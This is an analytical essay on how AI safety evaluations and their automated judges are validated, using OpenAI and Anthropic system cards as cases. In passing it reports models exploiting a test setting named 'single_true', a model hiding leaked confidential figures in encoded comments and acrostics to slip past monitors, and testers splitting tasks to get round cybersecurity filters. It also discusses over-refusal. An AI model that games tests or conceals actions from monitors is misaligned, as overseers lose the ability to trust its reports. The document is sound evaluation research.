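OpenAI has published pass marks of a sort for several biology tests. They are tests of capability rather than of harmful behavior, and reaching the threshold is a warning sign. The tests help OpenAI decide whether a model has reached the "Critical" level of biological capability under its Preparedness Framework. In the three newest, the model predicts the results of unpublished laboratory experiments, and the score depends on the real results, not on a judge. OpenAI reported these results for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, using the better score where it tested two versions:

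| Test | Measure | Indicative threshold | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| How mutations change a human protein, SHP2 | R² (higher is better) | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Which bat coronaviruses can enter which mammals' cells | Composite score (higher is better) | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| How a virus and its bacterial host's DNA evolve together | Prediction error (lower is better) | 9.40 | 12.58 |

OpenAI says that setting a threshold "is difficult" for all three tests. To set the thresholds, it drew on internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts. For the evolution test, it also used a simple forecast based on which mutations had recurred in other experiments.

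Fourteen is a respectable size for an Angoff panel. But experts on an exam panel have usually taught or supervised borderline candidates, and nobody has worked with a model that is barely capable of helping to design a new pathogen. Their answers also depend on how well predicting mutations in a harmless protein stands in for that ability. To judge the threshold of 0.60, a reader would want to know exactly what the experts had to estimate and how widely their answers varied. If half said 0.4 and half said 0.8, the average would be 0.60 and would hide that Astra had reached the level half of them considered dangerous.

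Another test, on finding errors in laboratory procedures, has a threshold of 36.4%, the 80th-percentile score among 12 experts with doctorates. Astra scored 48.4%. This kind of threshold is easier to interpret because it is based on people who took the same test, but with only 12 of them, the 80th percentile depends on two or three individuals. Exceeding the threshold shows that the model does better than most of these experts on the test, but it does not show that this level of skill is dangerous.

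OpenAI treats the thresholds as preliminary and expects to change them. The *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), from late October, still lists the three new tests. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the tests used to assess High and Critical biological capability from those that are only informational. This separation is useful for the decision inference because readers can see which scores are meant to count toward the assessment.

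OpenAI also retired two older tests. In one, models designed DNA sequences to bind strongly to certain proteins, and other models, mainly from a family called BPNet, predicted how strongly each sequence would bind. The threshold was beating a freely available design program 90% of the time, and Astra beat it 11% of the time. OpenAI dropped the test because a better score would show only that BPNet predicted stronger binding, not that the DNA would bind better in a laboratory. It expected real improvement to become harder to distinguish from designs that exploit BPNet's mistakes.

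The same reasoning applies to any safety judge. As models improve, a rising score may increasingly reflect the judge's errors. OpenAI could replace BPNet's predictions with laboratory measurements, but for many kinds of harm the best replacement for a judge is a panel of people, who may disagree.

The other retired test asked the model to find the one protein out of five that would bind to a target. The model wasn't supposed to know how many of the five would bind, but some earlier versions worked it out from a setting in the test software whose name included "single_true". OpenAI found this by reading the transcripts. Even a carefully chosen threshold for that test would have applied to an easier task than the one the experts had in mind.

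### Choosing the best of many checkpoints

During training, a developer saves many versions of a model, called checkpoints, and may release the one with the best test results. On average, that checkpoint's score overstates its safety, because choosing the best score favors lucky checkpoints as well as safe ones.

Suppose 20 checkpoints have a true harmful rate of 2%, and a perfect judge scores each on its own random set of 1,000 prompts. By chance, the lowest score will typically be about 1.2%. The probability that at least one checkpoint meets the 1.5% pass mark is more than 95%, although none should pass. Using the same prompts for every checkpoint reduces this effect, because an easy set of prompts then lowers every score, but doesn't remove it.

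Testing the winner again on fresh prompts solves this part of the problem, but not the part that comes from the judge. For example, the 20 checkpoints might be equally harmful but differ in style, so that the judge catches anywhere from 60% to 90% of their harmful outputs. With 99.9% specificity, it would flag about 1.3% of all outputs from the checkpoint with the 60% catch rate and 1.9% from the one with the 90% rate. The developer would pick the first. On fresh prompts the same judge would again flag about 1.3%, and the developer may take this as confirmation.

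Once a checkpoint has been chosen, people therefore need to label a new sample of its outputs. Using labels from the other checkpoints, or pooling labels from all of them, would overestimate the judge's sensitivity on the chosen one.

Choosing a judge can cause the same problem. If a developer tries ten judges or ten sets of instructions and keeps the one that does best on its labeled outputs, those labels will make the judge look more accurate than it is. Feng and colleagues say that developers should choose the judge on separate data or apply a statistical correction for multiple attempts. The simplest correction, Bonferroni, divides the permitted error rate by the number of attempts. For 20 checkpoints, a permitted 5% risk of passing an unsafe model becomes 0.25% for each, so each checkpoint needs a lower flagged rate to pass. A developer can apply this correction only if it has counted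 every attempt, including the ones it abandoned.

### People the filter blocks by mistake

The validity argument should also cover consequences. The most common consequence of using the filter described above is the refusal of a harmless request, which happens 999 times in every 100,000 requests.

Those refusals probably won't be spread evenly across users. If they were random, a specificity of 99% would give someone who sent 50 harmless requests a day a 39% chance of at least one refusal each day. Instead, most people might never notice the filter, while a toxicologist whose ordinary questions resemble the forbidden ones might be refused constantly. A specificity of 99% over all traffic is compatible with 50% for toxicologists. Some of them will switch to a model with weaker safeguards, which also reduces the harm the filter prevents.

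If the developer makes it easy to appeal, blocked users can report mistaken blocks. Appeals aren't a random sample, because many people give up and attackers can appeal too, so the developer should also have people review a random sample of blocked requests and record who was affected, as far as privacy allows.

A release gate can reward the same mistakes. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, another textbook chapter, notes that a model which refuses to discuss anything sensitive will do well on a test containing only harmful requests. It recommends adding harmless requests and counting how many the model refuses. OpenAI does this for Astra, reporting how safely the model handles harmful requests and how helpfully it handles legitimate ones, and found that it did better than its predecessors on both. When one measure improves and the other gets worse, someone has to decide how many nurses'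 legitimate questions the model can refuse in order to prevent one poisoning. Nurses and poison specialists should have a say, along with the people who built the judge.

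## What published safety reports say about their judges

Correcting a score for judge error requires the judge's sensitivity and specificity on the model being evaluated. Outsiders can usually get those figures only from the developer, and the obvious place to look is the system card, the safety report that a developer publishes with a model. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) says that the scores in these reports help the company decide whether a model is ready for release and which safeguards it needs. When Anthropic calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means that the model "scored better on a set of evals someone built".

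### Two headline scores

OpenAI measures how GPT-6 Astra handles harmful requests by the *safe completion rate*, the share of test conversations in which the model's response and actions don't break OpenAI's safety policies. OpenAI built the test conversations around difficult cases from real use that its existing models did not yet handle well, and it warns that the error rates therefore don't represent ordinary traffic.

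Choosing prompts this way also favors a new model. Suppose an old and a new model each respond unsafely to 500 of 10,000 prompts, and 250 of those prompts are the same. On a test made up of the old model's 500 failures, the old model scores 0% and the new one 50%, although they are equally safe. The real bias is surely smaller, because OpenAI's set needn't consist entirely of one model's failures. OpenAI acknowledges a similar effect in its fixed set of jailbreaks, where it expected older models to do worse because the prompts were designed to defeat them.

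Anthropic's nearest equivalent is the *harmless response rate*, the share of harmful requests for which the response did not facilitate the requested harm. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, one model with two levels of safeguards, gives this rate across 16 policy areas and seven languages. The first column below is for the API, the interface developers build on, with no system prompt (standing instructions to the model). The second is for claude.ai, Anthropic's chat site, where the system prompt includes safety instructions.

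| Model | API | claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 94.67% (± 0.73) | 99.53% (± 0.08) |
| Opus 5 | 96.34% (± 0.16) | 98.54% (± 0.14) |
| Sonnet 5 | 96.67% (± 0.15) | 99.20% (± 0.07) |
| Fable 5 | 96.94% (± 0.21) | 99.54% (± 0.07) |

Fable 5.1 scores worse than Opus 5 on the API and better on claude.ai, so whether it counts as "safer" depends on where people use it.

### What the cards disclose

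The next table compares the published evidence for these two scores with the evidence for a third kind of judge, the monitors that OpenAI uses to detect misbehavior in agents' records. The rows are adapted from the checklist for testing programs. "Not found" means the evidence is missing from the part of the card that reports the score. Someone may still have done the work, and Anthropic refers readers to its earlier Claude Opus 5 card for most of its method. Both cards date from September 2026, and the companies have since released newer models, including those in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

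| Evidence | OpenAI: safe completion rate | Anthropic: harmless response rate | OpenAI: monitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the score measures, under which policy | Partly: short definition, no grading rules | Partly: short definition and a public usage policy, no grading rules | Reported: a specific question for each type of test |
| The judge's identity and version | Not found | Not found | Reported: GPT-5.6 Sol and its reasoning effort |
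| Agreement with human labels | Not found | Partly: experts read transcripts, no agreement rate | Partly: staff read some disagreements, no agreement rate |
| Sensitivity and specificity | Not found | Not found | Partly: mainly combined into one number |
| Results by type of harm | Reported | Partly: separate figures for some areas | Reported for each test |
| Results by language | Not found | Partly: seven languages, combined figures | Not found |
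| Stability when the judge's instructions change | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| Pass mark and its basis | Not found: mentions a "safety bar" without a number | Not found | Not found: mentions a limit without a number |
| Checks after release | Partly: says monitoring will continue, no results | Partly: mentions monitoring, no results | Not found |

Neither company names the judge behind its headline score, which is surprising because doing so would take almost no effort. Anthropic doesn't say whether the grader is a model, though the number of responses makes that very likely. If a developer changes its judge between two cards without naming either version, readers can't tell how much of a change in the score is due to the judge.

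The definitions also leave room for dispute about what the tests should measure. In *GPT 5.5*, a commentary on an earlier OpenAI card, Mowshowitz objected that the mental health tests checked only whether the model had violated policy, when the important question was whether the response helped or harmed the user. OpenAI's mental health score for Astra is still the share of messages that comply with policy. A model could comply by giving a distressed person a hotline number and ending the conversation, which might leave that person worse off.

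Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation* asks researchers seeking grants to state exactly what counts as a pass or a fail and why it matters, and to count unnecessary refusals as failures alongside harm. Anthropic's own card meets the second request well, reporting that Fable 5.1 refused none of the harmless test requests on the API and 0.34% of them on claude.ai. The card is weaker on the first, because readers can't tell from it how the judge would grade a borderline answer.

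### What Anthropic's intervals cover

Anthropic's safeguards chapter doesn't explain what the ± figures mean. If they are ordinary 95% margins of error, the API figures imply about 26,000 responses for Fable 5 and just over 50,000 each for Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. Anthropic combined results with thinking on and off for models that offer both settings, which would explain why some models have about twice as many responses as others. The margins therefore appear to reflect only sampling error, which would not include the judge's mistakes or the effect of rewording its instructions.

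Fable 5.1's API figure is the exception. Its margin of ±0.73 implies only about 3,600 responses, while the model's claude.ai figure implies about 28,000. With 27,000 responses, the API margin would have been ±0.27. Anthropic may have used fewer responses or calculated the margin differently. For example, if the prompts are the same in all seven languages, counting each prompt once would give a margin of about ±0.71. That method might be better, because a model that mishandles a request in English will often mishandle its Korean translation too. If so, the other models' margins are too narrow.

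Fable 5.1's harmless rate on the API is 1.67 percentage points below Opus 5's. Judge error could account for the whole gap if the judge wrongly flagged harmless responses from Fable 5.1 more often than those from Opus 5, by 1.7 percentage points.

Most of the gap comes from requests about illegal substances, where Fable 5.1 tended to refuse the explicit request and then give related practical details. In one case, it declined to name an injection dose but described how to make an injection safer. Anthropic calls its grading "deliberately conservative" and says many of the flagged responses actively discouraged drug use.

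Conservative grading is sensible for finding possible failures, but it can distort a comparison between models by penalizing whichever one gives more harm-reduction advice. If the 16 policy areas are equally large, an area that accounts for more than half of the overall gap must have a gap of at least 13 points. The chapter gives no separate figure for illegal substances.

Anthropic noted in the Opus 5 card that the model's answers were longer and more detailed than desirable in some harm-reduction contexts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports a slightly lower harmless rate than for Opus 5, again mainly because of illegal substances. Anthropic evidently considers this a real fault in its models, and it may be right. Addiction specialists could label a few hundred of these responses to show how much of the drop comes from dangerous advice and how much from strict grading.

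### Graders that change between cards

OpenAI warns that its policies, graders and datasets change over time, so scores in older system cards generally shouldn't be compared directly with those in the newest ones. For comparison, it gives current scores for selected older models. But these scores may come from later versions of those models, so a difference between two cards can reflect a change in the model, the test or both.

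Testing programs mix some of last year's answers into this year's scoring to see whether the raters have become stricter. A developer could similarly have its old and new judges score the same stored responses. Suppose the old judge flags 4% of them and the new one flags 6%. If one card reports a harmful rate of 4% using the old judge and the next reports 5% using the new one, the newer model has probably improved, because the new judge is stricter.

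Anthropic changed one of its cybersecurity tests, in which an automated attacker tries to get a protected model to help with tasks such as ransomware. It removed two tasks, added seven and upgraded the model that checks for cheating, then reran the test eight times on each of four models. The four models' results can be compared with each other, but they don't show how much the upgraded cheating check changed the scores. Much of the scoring doesn't need a judge, because a program checks whether the attacker achieved its goal.

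Developers also find mistakes after publication. On September 22, 2026, 19 days after publishing the Astra card, OpenAI revised the model's HealthBench scores because of a misconfiguration. It had already removed a chart on how often models reason about being graded, saying it wanted to reduce confusion, and it later added results from updated versions of some alignment tests. OpenAI deserves credit for logging these changes publicly, but it didn't explain there what the HealthBench misconfiguration was or how much it had changed the scores. Both details would help readers decide how much to trust other scores produced with the same software. If the same mistake had affected a score that decided the release, the correction would have come too late to change that decision.

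### Better evidence about monitors

OpenAI publishes much more about a judge when it is testing the judge itself. In its monitorability tests, Astra performs a task and GPT-5.6 Sol, acting as the monitor, answers a question about what Astra did. OpenAI compares the answers with labels from a separate grader and reports a number for each test that combines sensitivity and specificity. This number doesn't show which kind of error is more common. For example, if the number is the product of the two, 90% sensitivity with 80% specificity gives the same result as the reverse.

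OpenAI's staff also read some of the transcripts, which changed what several scores appeared to mean. On a test of whether a model obtained permission before acting, most of the monitor's apparent misses on Astra were mismatches with the grader, whose "correct" labels were part of the problem. Sometimes the monitor and the grader differed on which file operation needed permission, and sometimes the user gave permission in a later message that the monitor didn't have access to.

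In another test, monitors that saw only the models' actions caught more of Astra's leaks of confidential figures than of Sol's. OpenAI explains that Astra usually hid the figures in conspicuous encoded comments, while Sol used subtler methods such as acrostics and image captions. Astra was easier to catch because it hid the leaks less skillfully, though it was just as willing to hide them.

Some of the results are based on very few cases. OpenAI leaves out tests of this kind if they have fewer than three positive cases, but a monitor that catches all three cases in a test could still have a true sensitivity as low as 37%.

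Unusually, OpenAI also says in the card that level 4, the highest severity rating in its replay of employees' coding tasks, has only ever appeared as a false positive or in artificial tests of the monitor. It gives no such detail about level 3, which it uses to compare Astra with Sol.

### Why Anthropic trusts its automated tools

Anthropic calls its automated behavioral audit the most comprehensive alignment test it runs. According to Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), the audit tests the model in thousands of simulated scenarios. The Fable 5.1 card has sections on the audit's potential blind spots and on the reliability of the whole alignment assessment. It also includes Claude's review of the assessment, which adds little independent evidence if Claude shares the errors of the models and judges involved.

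Mowshowitz raised a more general worry about automation in *Claude Opus 4.6*, complaining that most of an earlier card consisted of Claude evaluating Claude. He also asked whether a model that passed every test for a property would actually have it, which is essentially the question a validity argument has to answer.

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) is organized much more like a safety case than the system card. It divides its argument about misalignment into numbered claims and lists their limitations. One claim is that severe misalignment across a model's behavior in general is unlikely, given the alignment assessment. Others are that existing protections would probably prevent catastrophic harm from several kinds of misalignment. The limitations include the possibility that models recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes. An appendix describes how the company monitors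 internal use and evaluates the automated part of that monitoring. Separating the claims makes it easier for a reviewer to ask which ones would fail if an automated tool missed more than expected.

Anthropic's policy experts also read some of the test transcripts in each area. They found that Mythos 5.1 sometimes helped before finding out what the user wanted, or gave in on something it had earlier refused. It was also slightly more likely than its predecessor to voice an extremist persona when the user presented the request as an academic exercise. These findings are useful, and a percentage couldn't provide them, but Anthropic doesn't report how many of the judge's verdicts the experts would have overturned, so their review doesn't give an error rate for the judge.

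Anthropic researchers have published error rates for one judge in live use. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a short instruction, added after each of Claude's responses, that prompts it to assess the safety of the conversation, including the type of harm and a priority for human review. This requires little extra computation because the model has already processed the conversation. On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%.

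The stronger classifier is also an AI model, so 78% measures agreement between two judges. If the stronger classifier catches 80% of harmful conversations and has no false positives, self-assessment catches 62% of all harmful conversations (78% of 80%), plus an unknown share of the 20% the classifier missed. Its true sensitivity could therefore be anywhere from 62% to 82%. Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods hadn't identified. This is good evidence that the tool is useful, and also a reason to suspect that labels from other automated methods are incomplete.

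Another possible weakness of self-assessment is that a user who persuades Claude that a dangerous request is legitimate may also persuade the model that assesses the conversation. To find out how often this happens, people would need to label a random sample of conversations that both judges passed.

Anthropic also used an AI grader to check whether its cybersecurity filters block too much legitimate work. The grader picked out purely defensive coding sessions from real traffic, and Fable 5.1's filters blocked significantly fewer of these than Fable 5's had. The comparison is reasonable evidence of an improvement if the grader's mistakes don't favor one set of filters.

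Correct verdicts on individual requests may not prevent harm. Trajectory Labs, an outside tester, reported 11 possible failures of Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and found that its policy allowed the individual requests. In ten cases, the testers had split a task into harmless-looking parts, and in four of those they produced a working exploit with help from a less capable model. Anthropic expects that such models could do about as well on their own. Still, checking the filter's verdicts against the policy one request at a time would have marked them as correct in all these cases.

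### Scores without a published pass mark

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 even though its harmless rate on the API, 94.67%, was lower than that of any other Claude model in the comparison. The company may have a lower pass mark, or it may not use this score to decide on release. The chapter stresses that the claude.ai system prompt reduces many of the problems. In simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm, the model behaved appropriately from start to finish in 60% of those on the API (±14 points) and 94% of those on claude.ai (±7). Developers who use the API write their own instructions, and Anthropic encourages them to add comparable safeguards, so the case for releasing the model on the API depends partly on what these developers do.

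Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, raises a similar issue about biological risk. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that the newer model had not reached the company's higher threshold, but asks what kind of score would have. Without knowing that, outsiders can judge whether the decision seems sensible but can't check whether Anthropic followed its own rule.

Reaching a published threshold doesn't necessarily produce a conclusive result either. In a test of planning covert influence campaigns, a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored in the range associated with Anthropic's second tier of harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test seemed too easy for current models and used simulated people as targets. Both are good reasons to doubt the test, but Anthropic knew the targets were simulated before the test began, and that would have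 been an equally good reason to doubt a reassuring score.

### What the rules require

Anthropic's compliance framework covers the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. Neither specifically requires developers to report how accurate their judges are.

The European code comes closer to requiring developers to check their judges. Its signatories commit to evaluations with internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, and a score from an unchecked judge probably lacks internal validity. They also have to give the EU's AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the office asks. Five samples are far too few to estimate an error rate, but with 1,000 the office could have experts label the outputs and compare their labels with the developer's verdicts. The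 public might not see the result, since the full reports go to the office and developers publish only summaries.

California requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments with each new frontier model, including the results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The law sets no standard for how accurate the scoring must be. Because it concerns catastrophes, it has little bearing on most of what safe completion or harmless response rates cover, such as advice about drugs or eating disorders.

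New York's RAISE Act also covers published safety frameworks and incident reports. Illinois will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, and auditors could then ask for a judge's error rates even if the developer hasn't published them.

Government evaluators have also issued non-binding guidance. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's industry department (ISED) in a series from an international network of evaluators, recommends giving readers enough information to understand, trust and responsibly use the results. The principle is sound, but a developer could reasonably claim to have met it without publishing any error rates.

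### What a useful disclosure would contain

The Judge Card proposed by Weng and colleagues would show how much a judge's verdicts change when the developer rewords its policy. That would fill one of the two table rows marked "not found" in every column. Developers should report the card's results separately, because its overall score can count random variation between runs as a fault. Zhu's work implies that they should also report the judge's false positive and false negative rates against correct labels, and how often its pass-or-fail decisions are right.

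For a release gate, all this could fit into one paragraph per score. Here is an invented example:

> The judge is model J, version 3, and we last changed its instructions in May. Two experts labeled 1,000 responses from each model without seeing the judge's verdicts or the models' names, and agreed with each other on 94%. The judge catches 84% of the new model's harmful responses and wrongly flags 0.6% of its harmless ones. For the old model, the figures are 91% and 0.5%. Five rewordings of the instructions changed the new model's flagged rate by up to 0.4 percentage points. Our previous judge's flagged rate on the same responses is 0.3 percentage points lower. We set the pass mark at 2% before testing began.

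If this judge flagged 2.0% of the new model's responses, a reader could calculate that the true harmful rate was about 1.7%. The reader could also see that the judge is less sensitive on the new model, and that a result so close to the pass mark might depend on the wording of the instructions.

### Cost and secrecy

The human labels needed to check a judge's headline scores would have a modest cost, because the test prompts provoke so many failures. Anthropic's judge flagged 5.33% of Fable 5.1's API responses. Suppose experts labeled 400 of those and 600 that the judge passed, and agreed with every verdict. With 95% confidence, at most about 0.5% of the passed responses would then be harmful, and the judge's sensitivity would be at least about 92%. If two people each spent two minutes on every response, the labeling would take 67 hours in total. Anthropic already pays experts to read transcripts,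 so the main extra work would be to choose the responses at random, hide the verdicts and record the labels. Labels would cost much more for the rare failures that matter most, such as usable help with biological weapons.

The need for secrecy is a better objection to publishing these details. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help malicious users or is commercially sensitive. For example, attackers could use a table of a filter's sensitivity by language to choose which language to write in. The objection is much weaker for a release gate, where the judge scores test responses and doesn't block attackers. Publishing that judge's version and overall error rates would reveal very little. For filters, a developer could publish broad figures and give the details to outside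 assessors.

### Embedded assessors

Outside assessors are gaining better access. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team of six from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Anthropic can't veto the team's reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The assessors work within an agreed scope and publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

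Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* solely on Anthropic's internal version of the August report, and they call the review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions. Reviewers who see only a report can find gaps in its reasoning, but they would need transcripts to label to check whether a monitor missed something.

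METR (2026) had access to Claude Opus 5.5 for ten business days and tested it on five tasks. It was assessing whether AI was dramatically speeding up research at Anthropic, and explicitly did not assess the model's alignment. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. Even an excellent evaluation of this kind may provide no evidence about the judges behind the card's safety scores.

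Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports doubts about the state of the science and the evaluators' independence. The doubts about the science apply less to checking a judge, because the methods for comparing its verdicts with expert labels are well established. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends ways to design outside evaluations that can validly assess frontier models, and a check of the developer's own judge would be a natural addition.

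For the assessment to be independent, the assessor should draw the sample, including responses that the judge passed, and choose the people who label it. If the developer picks the transcripts, it can unintentionally leave out the judge's worst mistakes, for example by choosing only conversations that someone has already flagged. The assessor could publish sensitivity and specificity for each model without revealing any prompts. The developer would have to include the judge in the agreed scope before the assessor starts work.
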